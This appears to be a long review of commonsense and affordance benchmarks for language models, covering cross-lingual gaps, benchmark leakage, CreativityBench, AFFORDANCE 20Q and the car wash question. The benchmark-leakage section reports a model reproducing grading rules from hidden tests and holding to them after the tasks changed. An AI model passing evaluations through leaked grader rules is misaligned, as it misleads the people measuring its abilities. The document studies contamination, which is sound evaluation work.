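Some proprietary models averaged over 90% on both splits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 100% on the parallel questions in English but only 32% in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, a gap of 68 points. For the other six proprietary models, the gap between the best and worst languages was 66 to 79 points. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model tested, averaged 88.1% on European languages and 60.5% on sub-Saharan African languages.

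The 68-point gap comes mostly from language. The questions are the same in English and Ekpeye, so Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently had the knowledge to answer them. Its Ekpeye score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it understood very little of the Ekpeye text. The translations also suggest a language problem, since native speakers had to change an average of 274 characters per question in Ekpeye, compared with 25 across all languages. Some of the gap may come from translation errors that remained, because a single native speaker could approve a translation.

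Other languages show a lack of local knowledge instead. In Lingala, the best model scored 92% on the parallel questions but 72% on those written by Lingala speakers. The drop is larger than it looks, because the non-parallel questions have only two options and are easier to guess. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knew about 89% of the parallel answers and 44% of the others. Plateau Malagasy shows a similar drop, from 95% to 76%. The organisers interpret these drops as a sign that the model's cultural knowledge is weaker than its language ability.

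This is the most likely explanation, but the non-parallel questions also vary in difficulty between languages. In Isoko, the best model scored 96% on them and only 60% on the parallel questions. Human scores would help, but the organisers have them for only 12 language varieties, not including Lingala or Malagasy. The 15 people tested averaged 95.1%.

Both kinds of gap probably come from a shortage of text. A model cannot learn a language's words and grammar from very little text. With somewhat more text, it can learn to read the language but still miss facts that local people know and rarely write down.

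### Usual to whom

The prototypical use of an object also depends on where people live. In much of southern India, people serve meals on banana leaves, which would be unusual in Norway. A benchmark builder who uses Norwegian annotators would count this use as unusual, but a model could still answer the question easily because there is plenty of English text about Indian food.

Builders should therefore state whose habits a label such as "unusual" refers to, and collect the labels from people in that group. For a test in several languages, they need to do this separately for each language. Adding a local word to a question is not enough. *Global PIQA* notes that many of its culturally specific questions mention a local object or tradition but can be answered without knowing anything about it, because the rest of the question gives enough information.

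Translation can also change a question's meaning. The organisers had to drop a question about whether sugar melts or dissolves, because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. A builder who translates a question about an unusual use should check that the new language can still express the property that makes the use work.

### Counting objects and uses in a text collection

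The most direct way to find out whether a use is rare is to search a large text collection for it. The same tip can be worded in many ways, so searching for the exact question is not enough. A benchmark builder can record the object and the use in each question, list synonyms for both, and search for passages that mention the two together.

Some passages will mention both by coincidence, so the count needs a baseline. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of shared passages would be:

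expected = (passages with the object × passages with the use) ÷ all passages

Suppose a collection has 1 billion passages, of which 100,000 mention glue sticks and 200,000 mention coasters. About 20 would mention both by chance. If the builder finds 60, the words appear together three times as often as expected, but most of those passages may be shopping lists or craft projects in which somebody glues felt to a coaster. The best way to estimate how often the collection describes using a glue stick as feet is to have a person or a language model read the 60 passages and count the ones that do.

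A method from *IronLLM* (2026) could make the search more efficient. The paper scored each possible match on its overlap with the question (75% of the score) and the answer (25%), giving rare word sequences more weight than common ones. It kept any match that scored above 0.3 for closer checking. For the fine-tuning text, it also searched by meaning, and counted a match only if it tested the same thing as the benchmark question. A benchmark builder searching for unusual uses would need to relax that last rule, because a blog post about a trick reveals the answer even though it doesn't test anything.

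Counting takes computing power and many hours of reading, and it works only on text that the builder can search. If a model's training data is secret, the builder has to search an open web collection instead. That collection will usually be smaller, so a count of zero is weak evidence that the use is absent from the training data. If the real training text describes a use in 50 passages and the builder searches a random 1% of it, the chance of finding none is about 60% (0.99 to the power of 50). Builders can be more confident that a use is common than that it is absent, and should report "not found in this collection" instead of "new".

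### Writing new questions

A benchmark builder can avoid copying from websites by having people write questions from scratch. At the price Nangia and colleagues paid for questions by expert-trained writers, 500 questions would cost about $1,900 before any extra checks for unusual uses. *Global PIQA* relied on volunteers, but its organisers spent almost three months recruiting them and collecting the main batch of questions, then put the questions through further rounds of review.

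A model can't have read the exact question before if it was written by hand and hasn't been published, but the use it describes may not be new. Writers may remember a trick they once read, and some of the *Global PIQA* groups drew on websites. Even a trick that a writer invents may already be online. The builder should therefore also count how often the uses in new questions appear in the training text. Random pairing, which gave PACS its question about tying up hair with a plastic straw, is more likely to produce uses that nobody has described, but people have to reject many pairings that make no sense.

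### Keeping some questions private

Publishing only part of a benchmark keeps the rest out of training data. If the builder splits the questions at random, a model that has memorised the public part should do better on it than on the private part. Small differences will also occur by chance, so with 500 questions in each part and scores around 90%, the gap needs to be about 4 points to be good evidence of memorisation.

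This comparison only shows whether the benchmark itself has leaked. It does not detect tricks that a model has learned from other websites, because those tricks are as likely to appear in the private questions as in the public ones.

Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Researchers were able to find so many faults in HellaSwag because it was public. The builder of a private benchmark has to run every test or trust someone else to do it. The computing cost can be low, as testing seven proprietary models on *Global PIQA* cost about $314. But testing a proprietary model through its maker's servers means sending the questions to that company.

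Hiding the answers from a model during the test is not enough, because it may have seen them in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that 23% of the model Kimi K3.1's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, included grading rules that appeared only in hidden tests. None of its predecessor's attempts did. When researchers changed a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still applied the old one.

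### Renewing the questions

Regularly replacing questions limits how long a leak can matter and can show whether a model depends on familiar questions. MaxxBench's developers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

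These drops may overstate how much the models relied on memory, because the changed tasks may also be harder. Benchmark builders who write new versions of questions about object uses can check this by having people answer both the old and new versions. If people do equally well on both but a model does worse on the new ones, the model's familiarity with the old questions is the more likely explanation.

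The builder has to pay for writing, checking and human testing for each new version, and scores from different years can no longer be compared directly. Keeping some old questions in each version helps with comparison, but those questions are the most likely to have leaked. A cheaper compromise is to renew only part of the test each year, report scores on old and new questions separately, and retire any question whose trick has become common online.

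## Measuring the effect of rarity and of hiding the object's name

PIQA's scores cannot show whether unusual uses are harder for models, but later benchmarks can test this more directly. Some grade each use by how common it is and compare accuracy across the grades. Another hides the object's name, so a model cannot simply recall what people do with that object.

An early claim about rarity came from *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that language models reason poorly about uncommon affordances. For each of 2,368 objects mentioned in ordinary sentences, annotators decided whether a person could do each of 15 things with it, such as grasp it, ride it or write with it. However, the main results pool common and uncommon affordances.

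The errors they describe are better evidence of learned association. For "table salt", one model ranked sitting on it as the most likely use, apparently because of the word "table". The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are also far behind current ones.

### Building tasks backwards from a chosen use

CreativityBench, whose results on the number of distractors came up earlier, also varies rarity. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a catalogue of household objects and their uses, then turn entries from the catalogue into about 14,000 tasks:

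1. **List the objects.** GPT-5.2 listed objects found in eight places, such as a kitchen and a garage, and divided each object into at most eight parts.
2. **Describe the parts.** It wrote several versions of each part's physical properties, such as its material and stiffness, and of its current state, such as wet or full.
3. **List the uses.** It gave each part six uses. One was the intended use, and the other five were improvised uses graded from 1 (a last resort) to 5 (something people would readily do).
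4. **Write a problem.** The researchers sampled a use, and GPT-5.2 wrote a problem that it would solve, without mentioning the object. For dabbing moisture on a surface, the problem might be a small stain on a jacket when there is no wet cloth nearby.
5. **Remove better answers.** GPT-5.2 compared the chosen part with the other parts of the same object and with possible distractors. It rejected the chosen use or the distractor if the alternative seemed better or the choice was too close.

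The model being tested reads the problem and a description of every object, then names one object and one part. Each task has 3 to 12 distractors, so guessing would find the right object about 14% of the time, and both the right object and the right part about 2% of the time.

The catalogue has 3,816 objects and 157,427 uses, but it counts a full vacuum bag and an empty one as separate objects. GPT-5.2 started from 50 objects for each place, so there are probably only about 400 different objects.

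The table shows results for some of the ten models, in percent. The last column is the second figure divided by the first. People answered a sample of 100 tasks.

| | Right object | Right object and part | Right part, given the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3 | 21.5 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 | 47 |
| Average of ten models | 51.5 | 19.1 | 37 |
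| People | 45.0 | 14.6 | 32 |

Qian and colleagues interpret the drop between the first two columns as a failure of physical reasoning, in which models find a plausible object but not the part that makes it work. That may be true of many answers, but people did worse than the average model on both measures, which is strange for a test of common sense.

### Whether models do worse on rarer uses

Qian and colleagues measured how common a use was by its grade from 1 to 5 and by the number of similar uses in the catalogue. To count similar uses, they grouped uses with similar descriptions. They sampled from groups of 2 to 4, 5 to 10, and 10 to 50 uses.

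Models were less accurate on rarer uses by both measures of rarity. They did worst on uses from the smallest groups and better on those from larger groups. Nearly all the models also did worse on uses graded 1 or 2 than on those graded 3 to 5. Even when a model chose the right object and part, an automatic judge rated its instructions for rare uses as less well grounded in the object's properties.

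PIQA lacks this comparison, and with 14,000 tasks, such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But neither measure counts how often people describe a use in writing. A group's size depends on what GPT-5.2 wrote in the catalogue, which contains about ten versions of each object. A group of eight similar uses could therefore be one part of one object, described eight times. And a use that appears only twice in the catalogue could be common on the web.

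The grades mix rarity with practicality. In GPT-5.2's instructions, for example, breaking a spectacle lens and cutting tape with the pieces gets a 2 because it is dangerous and ruins the glasses. A model that avoids this answer may still be able to answer correctly that broken glass cuts tape.

Surprisingly, models did better when the distractors had affordances similar to the correct object's. Qian and colleagues suggest that several objects with a similar use draw attention to that use. For example, if three of the objects have a sharp edge, a model may infer that the problem calls for cutting.

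Rarity could also explain part of this effect. Distractors with a similar affordance are easier to find when the affordance is common, so the tasks that used them may have had more familiar answers. To rule this out, a benchmark builder could test the same problem and answer with both kinds of distractor.

### How many of the wrong answers would have worked

GPT-5.2 wrote the catalogue, the problems and the answer key, yet it chose the official object and part in only 18% of tasks. It may be better at comparing two parts side by side, as it did when making the key, than at searching through a dozen objects. But the low score could also mean that the official answer is one of several good ones.

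The ratings of wrong answers support this second explanation, at least for the stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated the feasibility of each proposed action from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2's instructions averaged 4.39 when it matched the answer key and 4.30 when it chose a different object altogether. GPT-5 Mini's instructions scored higher with the wrong object (4.46) than with the right object and part (4.26). This suggests that many of these models' wrong answers probably describe something a person could do. But Qwen3-32B's average fell from 3.23 to 2.69 when it chose the wrong object.

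Qian and colleagues argue that the official answers are still better, because the same judge preferred them to the models' wrong answers more than 95% of the time. But before each comparison, they showed the judge GPT-5.2's reasons for preferring the official answer. A fair comparison would present the two answers in random order, without identifying the official one or including GPT-5.2's reasons.

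They also checked a sample of the tasks by hand and report that 98% passed, but the sample was only 0.1% of the output, which would be about 14 tasks if it was drawn from the finished ones.

Ten people with a background in science or engineering attempted the 100 sampled tasks, then read the official answers and the reasons for them. They rated the answers 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness, so they found them mostly but not fully convincing. Qian and colleagues attribute the participants' low scores on the tasks to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. This is plausible, because comparing 90 parts on paper is tiring, but it would mean that the test partly measures patience.

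Disagreement with the answer key could lower a model's score on rare uses even if rarity itself didn't make the tasks harder for it. Suppose the official answer is the best one in 80% of tasks about common uses but only 60% of tasks about rare ones. A solver that always found the best answer would then score 80% and 60%. Disagreement is especially likely for uses graded 1, because that grade means people would hardly ever choose them.

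If this were the whole explanation, people should also do worse on rare uses. Qian and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to rarity than models were, which suggests that some of the models' drop is real. But 100 tasks are too few to be confident about this. Each group has only about 33 tasks and the success rate is near 15%, so the study could easily miss a sizeable difference between common and rare uses.

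Asking models to reason about each object's parts and properties before answering also made little difference. GPT-5.2 went from 14.2% to 14.0% on a tenth of the tasks, and Llama 3 70B from 19.5% to 23.0%. A similar instruction had helped GPT-4o much more on the four-option questions by Gjerde and colleagues. The instruction may have helped less here because the lists of objects are longer. More reasoning also cannot help a model whose workable answer differs from the answer key.

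Benchmark builders can estimate how many valid answers are missing from the answer key by collecting answers marked wrong from several models and asking people, without showing them the key, whether each would work. If people accept 10% of these answers for common uses and 40% for rare ones, much of the drop in accuracy from common to rare uses is due to gaps in the key.

### Testing the same kinds of use with pictures

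The same team repeated the test with images in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). They used the CreativityBench catalogue to build MM-CreativityBench, which has 333 test tasks. Each task gives the model a generated picture of a room, and the model can request a closer view of any object or part before it answers. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model without special training, chose the right object and part in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-5.4.

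Both of the earlier patterns disappeared or reversed. Models did no better on uses graded 3 to 5 than on those graded 1 or 2, and distractors with similar affordances generally made the tasks harder. Qian and colleagues suggest that when a use is more natural, more objects in the room seem suitable, and models are bad at telling them apart by sight.

Sample size may be part of the reason. If about half of the 333 tasks fall in each range of grades, a gap of less than about 9 points between the ranges could plausibly be due to chance for a model that scores around 20%, so a moderate effect of rarity could go undetected. Still, the text results alone are not enough to conclude that rare uses are harder in every format.

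In one published example, the official answer is debatable. A metal towel hook is pressing into a painted bathroom wall, and someone wants something small to put behind it to prevent dents. The official answer is a rubber end pad from a shower curtain rod, but an untrained model chose a microfibre towel. Qian and colleagues argue, correctly, that a towel could bunch up or slip, but many people would fold a corner of the towel behind the hook before taking apart the shower rod.

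They also trained two smaller models on 868 other tasks made from the catalogue, which shared no objects with the test. The training rewarded answers that the pictures supported over plausible answers that the pictures did not support. Qwen3-VL-4B's score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, more than twice GPT-5.4's score.

Most of this gain came from choosing the official part more often. When the model had found the right object, it also found the right part in 40% of tasks before training and 72% after. It may have learned to look more closely, as Qian and colleagues believe, and it did repeat itself less when inspecting objects. It may also have learned which kinds of part GPT-5.2 tends to choose, since the same procedure produced the training and test tasks. Testing the trained model on MacGyver problems, with people grading the answers, would help separate these explanations.

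### Hiding what the object is

Rarity tests only indirectly whether a model relies on familiar associations. Removing the object's name, which triggers those associations, is a more direct test. In one version of CreativityBench, models saw the objects' names but had to request each description. GPT-5.2 usually answered after two or three turns. In about 70% of the tasks it got completely right, it never requested the description of the object it chose.

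GPT-5.2 must therefore have relied on what it already knew about an object with that name. This isn't necessarily a shortcut, because somebody who knows what a key looks like can work out that it will cut tape without reading a description of it. But it means a right answer is weak evidence that the model used the properties in the task.

*AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) hides the object's name altogether. The benchmark is a version of Twenty Questions, with 1,009 games about 454 objects. The model sees eight affordances, such as "pierce through", and must pick the one that belongs to a hidden object, such as a knife. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size or surface. A second model answers them from a list of the object's properties and blocks questions such as whether the object is used for cutting.

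A language model first labelled each object's affordances, and people then checked every label, so the answer key relies less on a language model's judgement than CreativityBench's does. Three more annotators checked a sample, and their majority answer matched the key 85.2% of the time. The researchers also left out affordances that depend on hidden machinery, such as a microwave's ability to heat food, because no question about shape or material could reveal them.

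Guessing would score 12.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models at 45.9%, and GPT-5 scored 35.5%. Five people averaged 64.2% on a subset of the games. Most of the smaller models did about as well as a program that asked the same 20 questions in every game (24.8%). Better models than any of these are now available.

Jiang and colleagues then turned 295 of the games into ordinary multiple-choice questions that named the object. The models they tested scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far above their scores on the same games with the name hidden. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence of a recall shortcut. A model that does well when told the object is a knife, but badly when it has to learn that the object is thin, rigid and sharp, probably has a stored link between knives and piercing and has trouble deriving the affordance from the properties.

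### What else changes when the name is hidden

Hiding the object's name makes recall impossible, but it also requires the model to choose useful questions, keep track of the answers and decide when to stop. A model that could reason perfectly from a full description of a knife would still fail if it used its questions to ask about the colour of the handle.

There is good evidence that models had trouble asking useful questions. Jiang and colleagues calculated how much each answer narrowed the eight options, and found that answers helped in roughly the first five turns but added almost nothing after that. People had similar trouble. Around the tenth question, they tended to pick from the two or three remaining options, and some said they could not think of a question that would distinguish between those options.

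Some failures had even less to do with affordances. A game ended in failure if a model broke the rules for questions three times in a row. This happened in 36.4% of GPT-5 Mini's games, and excluding them raises its score from 22.8% to 35.8%.

Jiang and colleagues argue that good questioning is not enough by itself. They wrote a program that always asked the question that would narrow the options most, and it scored only 51.2%. But the program drew conclusions crudely, by comparing the answers with ten example objects for each affordance, so its mistakes could come from those examples. It still beat every language model while asking fewer than five questions per game, which suggests that better questions would have helped the models.

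They also gave the models rules about which properties an affordance requires, for instance that an object can pierce if it has a thin, rigid, pointed part. If the models mainly lacked this knowledge, the rules should have helped. All eight smaller open-weight models improved, by 4 to 15 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6 points.

The rules covered only about half of the options in each game, which created a new shortcut. Models chose an option that had a rule about 85% of the time, compared with 56% when no rules were given. Their scores rose by an average of 17.7 points when the right answer had a rule and fell by 25.0 points when it did not. The gain therefore partly reflects a preference for options with a rule.

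The name also gives a model more information than the object's usual function. Someone who hears "knife" knows that the object is rigid, thin and probably metal, and can reason from those properties. A high score with the name shown could therefore come from either recall or reasoning. People would presumably also do much better with the name, but Jiang and colleagues give no human score for that version. If people improved by 30 points too, a 30-point improvement by a model would not be a sign of a shortcut.

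A third version of the game would separate these effects. The model would receive the hidden object's full list of properties, without its name, and choose an affordance without asking questions. Comparing this score with the score from the name alone would show how much the name helps beyond the listed properties. Comparing it with the score in the questioning game would show how much having to ask questions lowers performance. The lists already exist, because the model that answers the questions uses them.

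### Checking whether models recover the name

Hiding the name would achieve little if models could work it out from the answers. To check this, Jiang and colleagues gave a model the record of its questions from 200 games it had solved and asked it to name the object in each. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 3.5% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5% and GPT-5 in 9.2%.

These models evidently did not need to identify the exact object to solve most of the games, but they may still have relied on recall. Given that an object is metal, thin and sharp, a model might classify it as a blade and retrieve the fact that blades pierce things, then fail the check by answering "razor" instead of "knife". It would be stricter to ask for the kind of object and count near misses as correct.

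The other check changed the object's properties in 30 games so that a different affordance became correct. In one game, a tool with a blade became soft and flexible. The old answer stayed among the options as a distractor. The figures in the table are counts out of these 30 games.

| | Right answers in original games | Right answers in altered games | Old answer chosen in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
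| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 15 | 0 |

The models rarely chose the old answer, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the format makes the models reason from the properties they collect. The changes in accuracy add little to the evidence because they are small and mixed; GPT-5's drop, for example, is four games.

The old answer was also a weak distractor. A model leans towards "pierce through" when it knows that the object is a knife, but here the prompt described the hidden object only as soft and flexible. Since models could seldom name the object, they had little reason to choose what a normal version of it affords. Showing the name along with the altered properties would be a harder test, because the model would have to rely on the description of a soft blade rather than on its associations with knives. The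 inflatable hammer question has this form.

### Interpreting a drop on rare uses

A model depends on familiarity if it does worse on rare uses than on common ones, while people do equally well on both and the answer key is equally sound for both. The text version of CreativityBench provides moderate evidence of this dependence. How the models got the rest of the rare uses right remains unexplained.

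The models could have worked out those answers from the objects' properties or used a shortcut that rarity does not affect. A use that is rare in GPT-5.2's catalogue can still appear in a model's training text. The wording of a problem may also point to the answer, because GPT-5.2 already had the answer when it wrote each problem. A model may also have learned that the answers to puzzles like these tend to be odd parts of ordinary objects, such as rubber feet and end pads.

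An answer-only test, in which a model sees the object descriptions but not the problem, would detect some of this. Qian and colleagues do not report such a test for CreativityBench. The large gains from training on MM-CreativityBench are a reason to run one.

Benchmark builders could learn more by varying rarity and the object's name together. They could write questions about common and rare uses and ask each one twice, once with the object's name and once with only a description of its properties. If a model relies on recalling what people do with an object, removing the name should reduce its accuracy most on common uses, because those are the uses it can recall. If accuracy drops about the same amount on both, the name was probably just a summary of the object's properties. People should also answer both versions, since some descriptions will be harder to understand than the names they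 replace.

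## Testing associations that do not concern objects

A model can also fail when every object in a question is used in the normal way. One example is the car wash question of February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive 50 metres to get a car washed. Models get it wrong because people usually walk such a short distance, but walking would leave the car behind.

A benchmark made only of unusual object uses would miss this error, because the misleading association links a distance with a way of travelling.

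### How common the error was

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question through Opper, a company that provides access to many models. When each model was asked once, 11 chose driving. When each was asked ten more times, only five chose it every time, and 33 never did. A survey company asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose driving. They chose between two buttons and probably answered quickly, so careful readers would do better, but people clearly make this mistake too.

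A right answer was weak evidence of common sense. On its first try, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the ten later tries, it made the same argument but chose walking. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. Wunderlich did not ask about any trip for which walking would be right, so the small model may just tend to choose driving.

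### Varying the distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues changed the distance and added a control question. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and which reveal the exact probability of each possible next word. After each question they added "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means walking is more likely than driving, a negative score means driving is more likely, and zero means they are equally likely. A score of +2.2 means walking is about nine times as likely as driving, and +13.8 means it is about a million times as likely.

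Li and colleagues first asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, using six wordings of the question. Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording, with average scores between +2.2 and +13.8. Li and colleagues also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three situations, the six models were right on 9 of 108 prompts. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 16 of 18.

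Next, they asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked about going out for coffee at the same distances. For coffee, the distance should decide the answer. For the car wash, it should make no difference. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how a model treats the need to bring the car:

- If the model ignores it, the car wash scores will match the coffee scores.
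- If the model gives it too little weight, the car wash scores will be lower than the coffee scores, but still above zero at short distances.
- If it settles the question, the car wash scores will be below zero at every distance and will hardly change.

A single question at 100 metres can't distinguish a model that ignores the car from one that gives it too little weight, because both answer "walk". The table shows each model's scores at 10 metres and the shortest distance at which it chose driving.

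| | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, drives from | Car wash, drives from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

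The six failing models fit the "too little weight" pattern. Their car wash scores were lower than their coffee scores, but fell with distance in much the same way. For Qwen3-32B, changing the errand from buying coffee to washing the car lowered the score at 10 metres from +8.4 to +4.9. This is a large change in the right direction, but walking was still more than 100 times as likely as driving.

GPT-OSS-120B's car wash scores also fell with distance. It answered correctly because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". Li and colleagues argue that anyone judging the model by its accuracy on the original question would have wrongly concluded that it had reasoned about the car.

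The slope alone doesn't prove this. A person might also feel surer about driving 5 kilometres than 50 metres, since the longer trip gives them two reasons to drive. But GPT-OSS-120B's other results support Li and colleagues' claim. In Wunderlich's test it chose driving once in ten tries, and it correctly answered only 48% of the CORE-100 questions in which an object has to be present.

### Problems with the coffee control

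A question about coffee leaves out both the need to bring the car and the word "car". Text often mentions cars and driving together, so this association could explain some of the difference in scores. If so, the real requirement affected the models' answers even less than the comparison suggests.

In another experiment that fits this suspicion, Li and colleagues kept the car wash as the destination but hid the goal or changed it, for example to buying a coffee. Models that had taken the need for the car into account should then have shifted towards walking. Instead, the effects were inconsistent in direction and smaller than those of changing the distance. A better control would have been a trip to the car wash for a gift card, which Li and colleagues used elsewhere in the study but not at the 14 distances.

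Adding "Final:" also makes a model answer without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B's scores favoured walking to get coffee even at 100 kilometres, which the model would presumably not recommend after reasoning. The scores therefore measure a model's immediate answer, which may differ from the advice a user would get.

The tyre question has a different flaw, which is that a model that says "walk" may have a good reason. Driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel, and Li and colleagues list it elsewhere as an example of an action whose preconditions are not met. Leaving this question out hardly changes the main result, since the six models were right on only 3 of the other 72 prompts.

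### Cues other than distance

Li and colleagues also wrote a broader set of 142 everyday scenarios in which the misleading cue could be a low price, a quick method or a familiar-sounding name. For 19 scenarios, they wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak cue. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or two miles away. The average accuracy of 14 models rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

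They then varied four other cues step by step, as they had with distance. These included the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service and how far somebody would have to carry a heavy purchase. Both of these cues affected the scores, but most of the six models tested still chose the right answer at every value.

The remaining two comparisons failed because of how they were set up. One varied how much time somebody would save by moving a very heavy object alone. No model's answer to the control question changed as the time saved increased, so the control did not show how much time would normally affect the decision. The other gave a nearby business increasingly car-related names to test whether models would recommend it for a tyre repair. The last name described a petrol station with a car care centre, which might well repair tyres, so recommending it was no longer clearly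 wrong.

### Impossible tasks with irrelevant numbers

In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave the error a name, salience bias. They argue that conspicuous details such as distances and prices draw a model into calculating before it has checked whether the plan can work. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot be carried out, of four kinds:

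- A tool lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water.
- The surroundings prevent the action, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water.
- The plan breaks the order of time or the limits of the body, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- A lookalike replaces something that has to be genuine, such as a photograph of banknotes used as money.

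A response counts as correct only if it identifies the problem and doesn't provide a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, and the lowest, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 8.8%. GPT-5.5 did better on requests with an unsuitable tool (52.8%) than on any other kind, although Wu and colleagues describe these requests as consistently the hardest.

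As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, these scores don't estimate how often models make such errors in everyday use. They kept requests that a strong model failed on, and rewrote those it handled correctly to make the problem harder to notice. The main results also include no matching requests that can be carried out, so a model that looked for a reason to object to every request would score well on SaliTrap, even though it would frustrate users.

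Scores were lower on requests with more irrelevant numbers, which is what the theory of salience bias predicts. But the requests with more numbers may also have been longer or harder in other ways. Changing only one distance in a question gives better evidence of a cue's effect.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They retested four models on cases where the models had identified the problem but complied anyway. When they revealed the problem in a new prompt, or asked only about the underlying fact, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the models had already identified the problem once. These cases made up about 20% to 60% of the four models' failures, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rest.

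### One model between 0% and 100%

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the wrong answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent. In two small studies of Anthropic's Claude models, however, the score depended heavily on the instructions given with the question, which is a reason to be more careful about that conclusion.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. Some sets included STAR, a method for answering job interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result. Others included facts about the user, such as that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway.

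| Instructions | Chose driving, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user | 6 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

STAR made Claude state the task before choosing an answer. It added no new information, yet it helped far more than telling Claude where the car was. With STAR alone, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct responses, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The rise from 17 to 19 to 20 correct responses could easily be chance with 20 tries each, though Jo attributes each increase to the information added.

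Less than two weeks later, Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tried the same short STAR instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose driving in all 20 tries and in all of another 100. Jo then placed the four STAR steps within more than 60 lines of instructions from a job interview coaching app. Claude chose driving in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

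Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage Claude to answer before it has worked through the steps. In one response from a separate informal test, Claude recommended walking, then worked through STAR and realised that the car had to be at the car wash. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the main results well. Under the profile that scored zero, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, so Claude was not simply reaching the right conclusion too late. The long instructions also told Claude to play a job candidate and to keep most answers under 60 words, and either could have affected the score. Jo would need to remove these instructions one at a time to find out.

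A score of 0% therefore shows how a model responds to a particular set of instructions. To call the error a lack of ability, a tester would have to show that it persists with other reasonable instructions. But a user who types in only the question gets bad advice whatever the cause, so a benchmark builder should report the score without special instructions as well as the best score with them.

The same caution applies to the 100% scores, because Jo never asked a question whose right answer was "walk". Li and colleagues tested comparable instructions on questions with and without the hidden condition and found hardly any improvement. One instruction was to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed on questions with the condition, but its error rate on questions without it rose from 12% to 43%.

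### Models of late 2026

Newer models mostly answer the original question correctly. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose driving. Claude Fable 5's answer included the phrase "a classic trick question", so the question's fame may have helped.

Slightly older models answered less consistently. GPT-5.5 chose walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car* but driving when Opper asked the same question another time. Claude Opus 4.7 chose driving when Opper put the car wash 50 metres away, but recommended walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car, but the carwash is 200m away*, which asks whether to walk "instead of drive". The longer distance should have made driving more attractive, so the wording or chance probably explains the change. Each result is a single answer, so together they show only that asking a model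 once is not enough.

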